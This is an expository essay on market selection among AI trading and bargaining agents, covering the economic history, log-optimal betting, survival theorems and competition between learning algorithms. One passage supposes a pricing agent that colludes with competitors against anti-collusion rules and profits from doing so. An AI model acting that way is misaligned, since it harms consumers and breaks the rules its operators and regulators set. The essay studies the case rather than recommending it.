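# Does market competition remove miscalibrated AI agents?

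## What it means for a market to select among agents

The market selection hypothesis is the claim that competition drives traders with inaccurate beliefs out of a market, or at least leaves them too little wealth to affect prices. Economists began making similar arguments in the 1950s, first about firms and later about stock and currency traders. The hypothesis is now relevant to AI agents, which are programs that decide on trades or offers by themselves and often hold money to carry them out. If it holds for them, agents with bad judgment are not much of a concern, because competition will remove them or limit their influence.

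Suppose two AI agents bet against each other every day on whether it will rain the next day. Rain falls on 60% of days, and nothing helps predict which ones. One agent puts the chance of rain at 60%. The other is overconfident and puts it at 80%. Each starts with $100 and stakes all its money every day, split between rain and no rain according to its own probabilities. The agents then share the whole pot in proportion to how much each staked on the correct outcome. For the first bet, the accurate agent stakes $60 on rain and $40 against, and the overconfident agent stakes $80 and $20. If it rains, the overconfident agent ends up with about $114 and the accurate one with about $86. If it stays dry, the overconfident agent ends up with about $67 and the accurate one with about $133.

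The overconfident agent therefore wins on six days out of ten but still loses its money. Each rainy day multiplies its wealth relative to its rival's by 4/3, and each dry day halves it. After ten days, six of them rainy, it has about $52 of the $200, and if rain continues at that rate, its share shrinks towards zero.

The bet determines what happens to the money, but what happens to the agent depends on things outside the bet. Its owner may switch it off, or may top the account up to $100 every Monday without looking closely at the results. Its developer may have sold the same program to a thousand other customers, some of whom tried it in a wet week and liked the results. This leaves three questions: whether biased agents lose money, whether losing money removes them, and whether the agents that remain are accurate or only profitable.

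### The argument in Alchian and Friedman

Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) sets out to explain how economists could predict firms' behaviour without assuming that anyone inside them knew how to maximise profit. He argues that nobody can know this under uncertainty, because each action has a range of possible results, the ranges overlap, and no action counts as the profit-maximising one until the results are known. In his account, the market selects firms afterwards by their actual profits, so firms that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their reasoning or motives. Alchian wrote that "even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits," because a firm only has to be better than its actual rivals.

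His illustration is a crowd of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where travellers will still be moving a day later, even though they chose at random. An onlooker might call the travellers still driving wise or foresighted, although they were just lucky.

Alchian illustrated the role of luck further with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the two players are even again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would be playing after a thousand years. Long survival in business therefore doesn't prove skill unless we know how many started and how much each of them risked. Alchian also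 thought that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the venturesome and lucky rather than the careful. Overconfident agents are venturesome almost by definition, so his argument gives fairly weak support to the idea that markets end up with mostly good forecasters.

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, used similar reasoning to defend the standard assumption that firms act as if they were rationally maximising their expected returns and had all the knowledge this takes. He compared them to an expert billiard player, who shoots as if he knew the physics and wouldn't be an expert if he couldn't get much the same results as someone who did. He argued that a business that behaves like a maximiser, whether from habit or by chance, prospers and gains the means to expand, while one that doesn't tends to lose resources and can stay in existence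 "only by the addition of resources from outside".

Friedman thought selection made it reasonable to treat the survivors as maximisers. Alchian claimed only that the survivors had done better than their competitors, and he warned that economists might be assuming too much if they expected behaviour to converge on the best possible action.

Both were writing about firms, but Friedman discussed currency speculators in another 1953 essay, on flexible exchange rates (discussed in Tavlas 2023). He argued that speculators can destabilise a currency in general only if, on average, they sell when it is cheap and buy when it is expensive, which loses them money. He allowed for one exception, which he thought unlikely, in which professionals profit steadily while "a changing body of amateurs" regularly loses large sums. In that case, every individual loser might leave, but new amateurs would replace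 them and the market would still have as many losers as before.

*Two Views of Speculation in Financial Markets* (Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research, 2010) gives the now-familiar reading of Friedman: irrational speculators lose their money, and survival of the fittest weeds them out. But the sentence it quotes from Friedman covers only the loss of money. That the losses then remove the speculators is a further claim, and it is the doubtful one for software. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) calls it a mistake to credit Friedman with the idea that markets select for accurate beliefs. It describes the idea as an old argument of the Chicago School of economics, and credits Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner with drawing out its implications for asset markets in the mid-1960s. A formal treatment came much later, notably in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley,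 2006), which worked out which traders survive when people can bet on every possible outcome separately.

*The Market Organism* also distinguishes selection from two other ways a market can predict well. Prices may balance the differing beliefs of many traders, so that their errors partly cancel, and traders may learn from prices what others know. An accurate price is therefore poor evidence that the market has driven out any traders.

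### Calibration, alignment and survival

An agent is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, rain falls on about 70% of the days when a calibrated agent gives it a 70% chance. A miscalibrated agent's probabilities are systematically off, like those of the bettor who gives rain an 80% chance when it falls 60% of the time.

Calibration is only part of accuracy. Suppose a third agent had a weather model that could distinguish two equally common kinds of day, one with a 90% chance of rain and one with a 30% chance. This agent and the one that answers 60% every day would both be calibrated, but the agent with the weather model would win money from the other over time.

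A misaligned agent pursues something other than what its owner or the market's rule-makers intend, however good its forecasts are. For example, a pricing agent might predict demand almost perfectly and settle into a pattern with its competitors that keeps prices high. It is well calibrated but misaligned with the rules against collusion. The overconfident bettor is miscalibrated but aligned, because it bets only to win money, which is what its owner wants. Its wrong probabilities lose money in the rain bet, but wrong aims do not necessarily lose money, and the pricing agent earns more because of them. So even if markets penalize miscalibration, they may not penalize misalignment, and may even reward it.

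The remaining terms describe what becomes of an agent's money over time:

- An agent's wealth share is the fraction of all the traders' wealth that it holds. The overconfident bettor with $52 of the $200 has a wealth share of 26%.
- An agent survives if its wealth share stays above some positive level in the long run. One that drops to 5% and never falls below that survives.
- An agent vanishes if its wealth share goes to zero, as the overconfident bettor's does.
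- An agent dominates if its wealth share goes to one, as the accurate bettor's does.

An agent that vanishes in this sense can still keep trading. The overconfident bettor always puts some money on both outcomes, so its wealth never reaches zero, and it could go on placing bets of a fraction of a cent for as long as someone keeps it running. Definitions in the literature also vary a little. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley define survival by what a trader consumes instead of what it owns. They count a trader as a survivor even if its consumption rises above some fixed level only rarely, provided that it keeps doing so forever.

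Wealth shares matter to everyone else because they determine how much each agent's opinion affects the price. On the first day of the rain bet, $140 of the $200 is on rain, so the market probability is 70%, halfway between the two agents' probabilities. After the ten days, it is about 65%. The overconfident agent is as overconfident as before, but it has less money to bet.

### Three channels of removal

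In the theory of market selection, markets select among agents through the agents' trading losses. This process is gradual and doesn't require anyone to know which agent forecasts better. But the losses fall on accounts, and an account is only loosely tied to the agent that trades with it.

The owner can also cut off an agent's funds or switch it off. This is abrupt, and it depends on what the owner looks at. Suppose the owner of both bettors keeps whichever is ahead after five days. The overconfident agent will be ahead if at least four of the five days were wet, which happens about one time in three, and the owner will then shut down the accurate agent. An owner who counts winning days will do even worse. But an owner can also remove an agent for reasons other than money, so misalignment could directly lead to removal. That requires the owner to notice the misalignment and object to it,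 and the owner of the colluding pricing agent may do neither.

The last channel is reproduction. Developers and customers copy some agents, build on them and train successors from them. An agent that people copy less often than its rivals becomes rare even if no one deletes it. Alchian treated imitation, innovation and positive profit as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. He expected firms to copy whatever the successful firms they observed had in common, largely because they could not work out the best action for themselves. Firms that imitate this way will copy lucky choices along with skilful ones. They also copy imperfectly, which Alchian regarded as a source of innovation, since an imperfect copy sometimes does better than the original.

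For a small trader living off his own savings, the channels of selection mostly produce the same result. When he runs out of money, he leaves the market, and few people ask him for advice. The channels diverge more easily for software agents.

Refunding an agent that loses money is the clearest case. Friedman held that outside resources keep a losing firm going, and an AI agent may receive them routinely. A company might run a trading agent to gather data or advertise a product, and book its losses as a cost. The agent then stays in the market despite losing money in every period. Replacement by newcomers has the same effect on the market as a whole. If users launch new badly calibrated agents as fast as the old ones go broke, the result is Friedman's changing body of amateurs, except that the number of amateurs doesn't limit the number of agents.

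Whether a market has removed a miscalibrated agent depends on whether we count accounts or models, since many accounts can run on copies of the same model. If a thousand accounts do, a loss that closes one leaves the other 999 trading on the same beliefs, so selection has removed an account but barely reduced the model's presence in the market. The error may also survive in a successor model trained on the same data.

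A developer can correct an agent's overconfidence overnight, which removes the bias without bankrupting the agent. An update can also introduce a new bias into an agent that grew rich on good forecasts. Its past record is then partly that of a different agent, and the wealth it earned with its old probabilities gives weight to its new ones.

### The agents that trade and negotiate

Reinforcement-learning traders learn by trial and error which orders bring the most reward, usually profit. Many never state a probability, so an observer has to infer any miscalibration from their trades. Language-model traders are large language models with tools, instructions and often an account. They read news, prices and sometimes charts, keep notes on earlier decisions, reason in text and place orders. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies in this field, 80 of them on systems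 whose trading decisions researchers had tested in some form of market. Some of the systems divide the work among several models in different roles, and some write their own trading rules as code. Many adapt as they go, through stored experience or further training, so the update problem arises even if no developer intervenes. Bargaining agents exchange offers with a person or another agent over a price or the terms of a contract. A bad forecast gets them a worse deal or no deal, and there may be no shared pool of wealth in which anyone could see their share fall.

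### Kinds of evidence

A theorem can establish whether biased traders must vanish in the long run, given certain assumptions about the market and the traders. No other kind of evidence covers the long run. But the theorem does not establish whether real markets meet those assumptions, or how long biased traders take to vanish, which may be longer than any software stays in use.

In a simulation, the researcher sets the true probabilities and the rule for removing agents, so they can vary one channel while holding the others fixed. But the reasoning can be circular. If the program deletes the poorest agents after every round, their disappearance is part of the design, and the interesting result is which agents became poorest. In laboratory markets, the traders are people or language models, so the researcher can observe real behaviour instead of inventing it, while still knowing what the asset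 is worth. These markets tend to be short, and the experimenter usually supplies the money.

Backtests run an agent on past prices. They can indicate whether a strategy would have made money, but they provide little evidence about selection, because the agent's orders normally leave the historical prices unchanged and no rival loses what the agent gains. They are also easily biased, since a language model may have learned in training how the period ended, and a list of today's companies omits those that failed along the way. Of the 80 systems that Xia and colleagues examined most closely, 48 had controls for this omission and 47 had explicit trading costs.

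Live trading records contain real prices and losses, but in most of them nobody knows the true probabilities, so a profitable agent may be accurate, lucky or paid for taking risks that have not yet gone wrong. As Borel's coin-tossers show, a record of winners means little without a count of everyone who entered. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs, avoid part of this problem. Each contract ends in a yes or a no, so with enough contracts a researcher can compare an agent's probabilities with what happened, and its calibration with its profits.

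## Theory: why wealth moves to the better forecaster

The rain bet, in which the overconfident agent lost its money despite winning on most days, is a simple case of a standard model of asset markets. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) describes the model for any number of agents and outcomes. In each round, one of several outcomes occurs, with probabilities that never change. Each outcome has its own Arrow security, which pays one unit of money if that outcome occurs and nothing if it doesn't. Agents can therefore bet on every outcome separately, which makes the market complete. The results also apply to markets with enough different shares and bonds for agents to combine them into the same payoffs as Arrow securities.

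For simplicity, the agents' total wealth is one unit, and there is one unit of each security. In every round, each agent spends all its wealth on securities, divided however it likes. The price of a security is then the total amount the agents spend on it. If every agent divides its wealth by its own probabilities, the price equals the wealth-weighted average of those probabilities. In the rain bet, the price of rain started at 0.70, but it would have started at 0.75 if the overconfident agent had begun with three times the accurate agent's wealth.

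The agents also take prices as given, ignoring the effect of their own purchases. This assumption is reasonable in a large market but hard to justify when two agents own everything.

### Log-optimal betting

An agent follows the log-optimal rule, or Kelly rule, when it splits its wealth across outcomes in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, trace it to J. L. Kelly's 1956 work on repeated bets at fixed odds. The rule gives wealth the fastest expected long-run growth. The agent doesn't need to look at prices to follow it. An agent that gives rain a 60% chance puts 60% of its wealth on rain, even when the price is 0.70 and the bet looks expensive.

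Spreading money over both outcomes, as the rule requires, puts only part of it at risk. At a price of 0.70, an agent that put $70 on rain and $30 against would get $100 back whether or not it rained. Putting $60 on rain and $40 against, as the accurate agent did in the rain bet, is a moderate bet that the price overstates the chance of rain. This bet grows as the price gets further from the agent's own estimate.

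The algebra is short. Suppose an agent thinks the chance of rain is q and spends a fraction a of its wealth on rain, at price p. Its wealth is multiplied by a/p if it rains and by (1 − a)/(1 − p) if it stays dry, so the expected growth in the log of its wealth is

q log(a/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

The log of a quotient is a difference of logs, so the prices form a separate term that the agent's choice of a doesn't affect. The remaining term, q log a + (1 − q) log(1 − a), is largest when a = q.

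At a price of 0.70, an agent that maximised expected money would instead put the whole $100 on no rain, where each dollar returns $1.33 on average. The first rainy day would wipe it out. Blume and Easley cite a 1961 result by Leo Breiman that traders who maximise the expected log of their returns, rather than the expected returns themselves, are the most likely to survive in the long run. Easley and colleagues add that any agent that keeps betting nothing on a possible outcome will vanish, however good its other forecasts are.

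### Why prices cancel

An agent's wealth depends on prices, and prices depend on what everyone else is doing, so it might seem hard to work out who wins without tracking the whole market. But comparing two agents at a time removes the problem. Suppose agent A gave probability a to the outcome that occurred, agent B gave it probability b, and its price was p. Then

A's new wealth = A's old wealth × a/p

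B's new wealth = B's old wealth × b/p.

Dividing the first line by the second cancels p, so the ratio of A's wealth to B's is multiplied by a/b. If foolish traders push up the price of rain, A and B both do better on dry days and worse on wet ones, but the price changes their wealth by the same factor.

Taking logs turns the multiplication into addition, so each round adds log a − log b to the log of the wealth ratio. A forecaster's log score is the log of the probability it gave to what happened, so over any period the log of the wealth ratio changes by exactly the difference between the two agents' total log scores. This requires no assumption about how the outcomes come about.

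If the true chance of rain is always q and the agents' probabilities for rain stay fixed at a and b, the law of large numbers gives the average change per round. It is easiest to write using relative entropy, which measures how much log score an agent gives up per round, on average, compared with one that knows the true chances:

I(a) = q log(q/a) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − a)).

This is zero if a = q and positive otherwise. The log of A's wealth relative to B's grows by I(b) − I(a) per round on average. With more than two outcomes, the formula has one term for each outcome. The agent with the lowest relative entropy gains on every other agent, and its share of the total wealth approaches 100%.

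Two agents that assign the same probabilities get the same log score, so trading never changes the ratio of their wealth. The market therefore can't select between two copies of a model that bet the same way.

Blume and Easley point out that the same arithmetic describes a forecaster who learns by Bayes' rule. If a forecaster starts by giving equal weight to the hypotheses that rain has a 60% chance and an 80% chance, the weights become 43% and 57% after one rainy day. These are also the two agents' shares of the wealth after one rainy day in the rain bet. Wealth shares therefore act as degrees of belief, and the market price is this forecaster's prediction.

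Blume and Easley conclude in *The Market Organism* that selection in their model can't make the market more accurate than its best-informed trader. A Bayesian who considers only wrong hypotheses settles on the one nearest the truth. Similarly, if every trader is wrong, the least wrong one ends up with almost all the wealth, and prices settle on that trader's mistaken probabilities.

### How long it takes

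Suppose the true chance of rain is 60% and one agent knows it. A rival that believes 70% has a relative entropy of

0.6 log(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.0226,

using natural logs. It loses a little over 2% of its wealth relative to the accurate agent in a typical round, so its relative wealth halves in about 31 rounds. A rival that believes 61% loses only about 0.00021 a round and needs about 3,300 rounds. The cost of an error grows roughly with its square, so an error a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as long to do the same damage. Selection is therefore fairly quick to punish large errors but very slow with small ones.

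Luck can keep the biased agent ahead for many rounds. For the agent that believes 70%, a rainy day raises the log of its relative wealth by 0.154, and a dry day lowers it by 0.288. Both changes are many times the average loss of 0.0226 a round, and the standard deviation is about 0.216 a round. The expected loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, so the expected loss eventually becomes larger, but it takes about 370 rounds to exceed two standard deviations. After 31 rounds, the biased agent is still ahead about one time in four.

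For the agent that believes 61%, the expected loss exceeds two standard deviations only after about 38,000 rounds, or over a century of daily bets. After 1,000 rounds, that agent is still ahead of the accurate one more than a third of the time, so an owner comparing the two accounts would have little chance of telling which agent forecasts better.

Selection may also be slow in financial markets. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studied a model in which some investors know the economy's average growth rate and others are wrong about it. If the investors are otherwise alike, the mistaken ones can't survive in the limit. But when Yan gave the model realistic parameter values, selection was "excessively slow".

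Wealth moves faster when an investor can be wrong about more things. Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013), in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, found much heavier losses in a market with many assets than earlier work had found with one. In their calibrated model, an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20% loses almost 95% of their wealth in about 25 years. In the betting model, relative entropies add up across independent events, which may explain the difference. An agent that gave 61% to a hundred separate events a day, each with a true chance of 60%, would see its relative wealth halve in about 33 days, compared with nine years for one event a day.

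This could make selection much faster for software agents, which can place many bets, but only if the events they bet on are independent. A thousand trades that all depend on the same interest-rate decision provide about as much evidence as one large trade.

Other processes may also be faster than selection. Blume and Easley (2008) contrast the housing market in Ithaca, New York, where sales are infrequent and people may learn from one another faster than they trade, with well-developed financial markets, where learning may be much slower than trading. They expect shifts in wealth to be the main force only in the financial markets. For AI agents, the speed of selection should be compared with how often developers update or replace them. If a model trades once a day and is replaced within a year, a one-point error will barely reduce its wealth in that time.

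### Log score and calibration

So far the true chance has been constant, so an agent with fixed probabilities could be right only if it was calibrated. When the chance varies, a better-informed agent, like the one with the weather model, can beat a calibrated agent even if it is itself miscalibrated. Suppose the true chance of rain alternates between 80% and 20%. One agent misses the pattern and forecasts 50% every day. It rains on half of all days, so this agent is calibrated. Another detects the pattern but exaggerates it, forecasting 90% and 10%. It is overconfident, since rain falls on only 80% of the days when it forecasts 90%.

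Compared with an agent that knows the true chances, the calibrated agent loses about 0.193 a round in log score and the overconfident agent only about 0.044. If these two are the only traders, the calibrated agent's wealth relative to the other's halves about every five rounds, and the overconfident agent ends up with almost all the wealth. This happens because the log score penalises missing information as well as miscalibration, and here the calibrated agent's missing information lowers its score more than overconfidence lowers the other agent's.

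If the two agents start with equal wealth, prices first become more accurate and then less accurate. The price of rain starts at 0.70 on the wetter days and 0.30 on the drier ones. When the overconfident agent holds three-quarters of the wealth, the prices are exactly right, at 0.80 and 0.20. As it keeps winning, they move towards 0.90 and 0.10, which are further from the truth, in relative entropy, than the starting prices. This happens because the calibrated agent's less informed forecasts had been offsetting the other agent's overconfidence, and they affect prices less as the calibrated agent loses wealth.

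The result depends on how overconfident the informed agent is. If it forecast 97% and 3%, it would lose about 0.225 a round, and the agent that forecasts 50% every day would win. Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, found a similar result in a more complex model in which investors estimate the economy's growth from its output and a public signal. An investor who wrongly dismisses an informative signal as noise can survive, while one who greatly overrates the signal disappears.

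This kind of overconfidence is also easier to correct than ignorance. An owner who noticed that the agent's 90% forecasts came true 80% of the time could replace every 90% with 80% and every 10% with 20%, and the agent would then lose nothing. No such adjustment would help the agent that forecasts 50% every day, because its forecasts don't distinguish one day from another.

### The general theorems

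In the betting model, every agent reinvests everything and bets in proportion to its beliefs. Real traders also spend some of their wealth, and they may want more or less risk than the log-optimal rule prescribes. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, starts from a result by Blume and Easley (1992). If all agents save the same fraction of their wealth, those that maximise the expected log of next period's outcomes eventually hold all the wealth. But if no agent follows that rule, the agents that prosper most needn't be the ones that predict best.

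A variation on the rain bet shows how accurate agents can lose. Suppose an agent knows that the chance of rain is 60% but always splits its money evenly because it was instructed to diversify. It gives up about 0.020 a round compared with an agent that bets 60% and 40%. A rival that wrongly believes the chance is 65%, and bets accordingly, gives up only about 0.005. The rival ends up with the money because an agent's beliefs affect its wealth only through its bets.

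Sandroni showed that the link between accuracy and wealth holds again when agents choose both how much to save and how to invest according to their own preferences. If agents are equally patient, those that predict accurately prosper most, whatever their attitudes to risk. They drive inaccurate agents out of the market, and prices come to reflect correct beliefs.

Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* extended this result to any efficient allocation, meaning one in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Trade among price-taking agents in a complete market leads to such an allocation. The theorem requires the economy's total resources to stay between two fixed positive limits, but it allows agents to differ in patience.

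They measure patience by a discount factor, the weight that a trader puts on consumption one period later relative to consumption now. For outcomes with constant probabilities, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* combines patience and accuracy in a single number, the survival index:

survival index = log(discount factor) − relative entropy of the trader's beliefs.

Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes. If all traders are equally patient, the first term is the same for everyone, so only accuracy affects survival. Otherwise, patience can make up for bad forecasts. An accurate trader with a discount factor of 0.95 has an index of about −0.051. A trader that puts an event's probability at 70% when it is really 60%, but has a discount factor of 0.98, has an index of about −0.043, so the accurate trader vanishes. If the mistaken trader instead believes 61%, a discount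 factor 0.02% higher than the accurate trader's is enough to cancel out the error.

The reason is easiest to see with traders who have logarithmic utility, because they spend a fixed fraction of their wealth each period and invest the rest. A trader with a discount factor of 0.95 spends 5%, and one with a discount factor of 0.98 spends 2%. An AI agent doesn't consume, but its owner may withdraw profits or charge computing costs to its account, which has much the same effect. An accurate agent whose owner withdraws 5% every round will lose wealth relative to a moderately biased one whose owner withdraws 2%.

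Traders can tie for the highest index. Suppose rain has a 50% chance, and two equally patient traders believe 60% and 40%. Their beliefs are equally far from the truth, so neither gains on the other on average, and the log of their wealth ratio is a random walk. Each will at times hold almost all of their combined wealth, and the price will keep moving between 0.40 and 0.60. *The Market Organism* shows that with four or more possible outcomes, a trader can tie for the highest index and still see its share of wealth shrink toward zero, if its beliefs lie between those of the others it ties with. This can happen to a trader whose beliefs are exactly right but who is less patient than the others.

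Risk aversion doesn't appear in the index at all. It affects how much a trader will pay to avoid a loss, so this is surprising, but it follows from what an efficient allocation requires. The extra satisfaction that a trader gets from a little more consumption is its marginal utility. In an efficient allocation, for any two traders i and j after any sequence of outcomes,

(i's marginal utility)/(j's marginal utility) = constant × (j's discount factor/i's discount factor)^t × (j's probability/i's probability),

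where t is the number of periods and the probabilities are those that each trader gave to the whole sequence. The right-hand side contains only patience and beliefs. If j has the higher survival index, it grows without limit.

The left-hand side must then grow without limit too. Trader j's marginal utility can't fall to zero, because j can't consume more than the economy's total, which is bounded. So i's marginal utility must rise without limit, which happens only if i's consumption falls to zero. Risk aversion affects how quickly consumption falls as marginal utility rises, but for every trader in the model, consumption falls to zero as marginal utility rises without limit.

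The argument depends on the limit on total resources. In an economy that grows forever, j's consumption can also grow forever and j's marginal utility can fall towards zero, so i's consumption doesn't have to vanish. Yan's model has a growing economy, and its survival index includes risk aversion as well as patience and accuracy.

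## Theory: competition between learning algorithms

Most of the agents so far have fixed beliefs, but trading programs usually change theirs as results come in. Easley and colleagues put learning agents into the betting market and worked out which kinds survive. They compared Bayesian learners, which economists tend to study, with no-regret learners, which computer scientists tend to study. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of possible models of the world and shifts its confidence among them as evidence arrives. No-regret learners can do without such a list, and they come with guarantees that hold even if an opponent picks the outcomes.

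### Regret

An agent's regret is the log wealth earned by the best fixed strategy, chosen in hindsight, minus the log wealth the agent earned. In the betting market, a fixed strategy is one split of wealth between the outcomes, used in every round. Over the ten days of the rain bet, six of them rainy, the best fixed split was 60/40. The accurate agent used that split, so its regret was zero. The overconfident agent bet 80/20 and had a regret of about 1.05, so it ended up with e^(−1.05), or about 35%, of the accurate agent's money.

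If seven of the ten days had been rainy, the best split would have been 70/30, and even the accurate agent would have had a regret of 0.22. Knowing the true chances doesn't eliminate regret, because the best split is chosen after the outcomes are known and so reflects luck as well as the true chances. Easley and colleagues show that the expected regret of an agent that knows the true chances levels off, approaching (S − 1)/2, where S is the number of outcomes, so it is about 0.5 in the rain bet.

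Regret also applies to ordinary investments. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), a textbook, measures it against the best investor who returns to the same proportions of each asset after every trading period. Minimising regret then means maximising wealth relative to that investor.

An algorithm is no-regret if its regret per round falls to zero whatever the outcomes are. The name is a little misleading, because total regret can grow forever as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. A simple example is a counting rule that bets this fraction of its wealth on rain:

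(rainy days so far + 1)/(days so far + 2).

It starts at one half and then follows the observed frequency. After T rounds its regret is at most log(T + 1), and typically about half of log T in the rain bet. Computer scientists regard this as very good. *Efficient Online Portfolio with Logarithmic Regret* (Luo, Wei and Zheng, 2018) gives N log T as the optimal rate for a portfolio of N assets.

### The regret gap

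Two agents in the same market see the same outcomes, so they have the same best split in hindsight. If we subtract one agent's regret from the other's, this benchmark cancels:

log(A's wealth/B's wealth) = B's regret − A's regret + log(A's initial wealth/B's initial wealth).

This restates the earlier result about log scores, and it holds after every round. The main theorem in Easley and colleagues follows from it. An agent survives if and only if its regret stays within some constant of every competitor's, however long they trade. If its regret exceeds even one competitor's by an amount that grows without limit, it vanishes.

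In a market, an agent with regret of log T eventually drives out one with regret of 2 log T. The second agent's wealth relative to the first's falls as 1/T, so if they start equal, it has a thousandth as much after 1,000 rounds. Computer scientists usually ignore constant factors, and would describe the two regrets as the same order of growth.

### Why logarithmic regret leads to extinction

Suppose a Bayesian thinks the chance of rain is 60%, 70% or 80%, with equal confidence in each, and the truth is 60%. It bets as if it had divided its $100 equally among three accounts and always used a different model to bet with each. The account that uses the true model always has a third as much money as an agent that knew the truth and started with $100. So the Bayesian never has less than a third of that agent's wealth, and its regret never exceeds that agent's by more than log 3, or about 1.1.

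After t rounds, the counting rule's estimate is typically off by an amount proportional to 1/√t. The loss from an error grows with the square of the error, so the rule loses about 1/(2t) on average in round t. Over T rounds, these losses add up to roughly half of log T, which grows without limit. The Bayesian's wrong sub-accounts shrink exponentially, so its total loss stays finite.

After 10,000 rounds, the counting rule's regret averages about 4.4 and the Bayesian's about 1.6, so the counting rule typically has about 6% as much money as the Bayesian. After a million rounds, it has about 0.6%.

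Easley and colleagues simulated a similar contest, in which one outcome had a 70% chance and both learners considered the models 60%, 70% and 80%. The no-regret learner used the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which favours options that have done well or that it has rarely tried. As the theorem predicts, the Bayesian drove it out of the market. When two Bayesians competed, one with three models and the other with those three plus a fourth, both survived. The one with fewer models stayed richer because it had put more initial weight on the true model. With prior weights of a third and a quarter on that model, their wealth should settle at a ratio of 4 to 3. When two UCB learners used the same two lists, they ended up about equally rich, and the shorter list helped only at the start.

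A market can remove even an agent that becomes calibrated. The counting rule's forecasts converge on the true chance of rain, but it still vanishes because a rival learns that chance faster. The rival's advantage comes from considering only a short list of possible chances, not from using Bayes' rule. A Bayesian that gives equal weight to every chance from 0% to 100% makes the same forecasts as the counting rule, so it vanishes too.

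### Bayesians with small errors

If the true model isn't on a Bayesian's short list, the Bayesian settles on the nearest model and loses about the same amount in every round, so its regret grows in proportion to time. Easley and colleagues prove that its share of wealth goes to zero against any no-regret learner, however close its best model is to the truth.

Learning can even make such an agent worse. Suppose the true chance of rain is 60%, but the agent considers only 50% and 70% possible and starts out giving them equal weight. Its first bet is right, because the average of the two is 60%. But 50% is slightly closer to the truth in relative entropy, so the agent eventually becomes almost certain of 50% and does not return to 60%.

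An agent that reacts too weakly to evidence can avoid this. *Under-reaction* (Massari, 2025) studies agents that move only part of the way from their old confidence levels to the ones Bayes' rule gives. Economists often treat such under-reaction as a bias. Massari proved that an agent of this kind never vanishes against a Bayesian with the same list of models. If a mixture of the models is more accurate than any one of them, and the under-reaction is strong enough, the Bayesian vanishes instead. His agents also consume part of their wealth, so the result doesn't depend on reinvesting everything.

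But under-reaction isn't always the best rule. Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani, in *Market selection and learning under model misspecification*, compared four learning methods in two cases where every model was wrong, and found it hard to rank the four methods by long-run performance.

Easley and colleagues also consider a Bayesian agent that has the truth on its list but updates slightly unevenly, giving a little too much weight in each round to either the new observation or its previous beliefs. The two errors are equally likely and average out to zero, but the agent never settles on the truth. Its regret grows in proportion to time, and it vanishes against any learner that does converge.

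This happens because the errors multiply. Weighting old evidence 1% too heavily in one round and 1% too lightly in another multiplies its weight by 1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999. Over many rounds, that weight shrinks toward zero, and the agent's confidence keeps changing with recent results.

The theorem gives no rate for this, and the damage from very small errors may be negligible. With errors of 1%, old evidence typically takes about 14,000 rounds to lose half its weight, so the agent can use thousands of past rounds. That is usually more than enough to tell a 60% chance from an 80% one. A missing model is probably the more serious problem in practice.

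### How long a biased agent stays ahead

A Bayesian with a nearly correct model can do well at first, because it settles on that model quickly while a no-regret learner is still estimating. Easley and colleagues calculate roughly how long it takes before its rival is expected to hold more than half the wealth. If the model's probability of rain is off by ε, it loses at least about 2ε² per round. The lead therefore lasts until

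2ε²τ = the rival's regret after τ rounds,

ignoring constants. The table gives the solutions for errors of ten points and one point, along with the upper bounds that the paper derives.

| Rival's regret | Upper bound | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (set to 1) | order 1/ε² | 50 rounds | 5,000 rounds |
| log τ | order 1/ε³ | about 280 rounds | about 55,000 rounds |
| √τ | order 1/ε⁴ | 2,500 rounds | 25 million rounds |

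For the last entry, 2 × 0.0001 × τ = √τ gives √τ = 5,000, so τ is 25 million. That many trades would take about 290 days at one a second, day and night, or about 68,000 years at one a day. The speed of selection therefore depends heavily on how fast the best rival learns, and among slow learners a slightly biased agent could stay the richest for as long as anyone runs it.

These figures are rough. The regret bounds for known algorithms usually describe the worst case, so a rival may do better and take over sooner. But constants can make the lead last much longer. In one of the paper's simulations, a Bayesian whose nearest model was 80% competed with a UCB learner that had the true value of 70% on its list. The UCB learner held almost all the wealth for almost all of the second half of the million rounds. But during the first 10,000 rounds, the Bayesian held half the wealth about half the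 time. It stayed competitive for much longer than the 280 rounds in the table, probably because the UCB learner spent many early rounds trying out poor models.

### When the environment changes

In the cases so far, the true chances have been constant. A single change in them can ruin a Bayesian, even if both the old and the new chances are on its list.

Suppose rain has a 75% chance for 600 days and then a 25% chance for 300 days, and the Bayesian considers only two models, a constant 75% chance and a constant 25% chance. By day 600, it has seen about 300 more rainy days than dry ones. After the change, that difference shrinks by about one every two days, so the old evidence would take about another 600 days to cancel. On day 900, the Bayesian is still almost certain that rain has a 75% chance. Over the last 300 days, its wealth relative to an agent that knew about the change falls by a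 factor of three every two days, on average.

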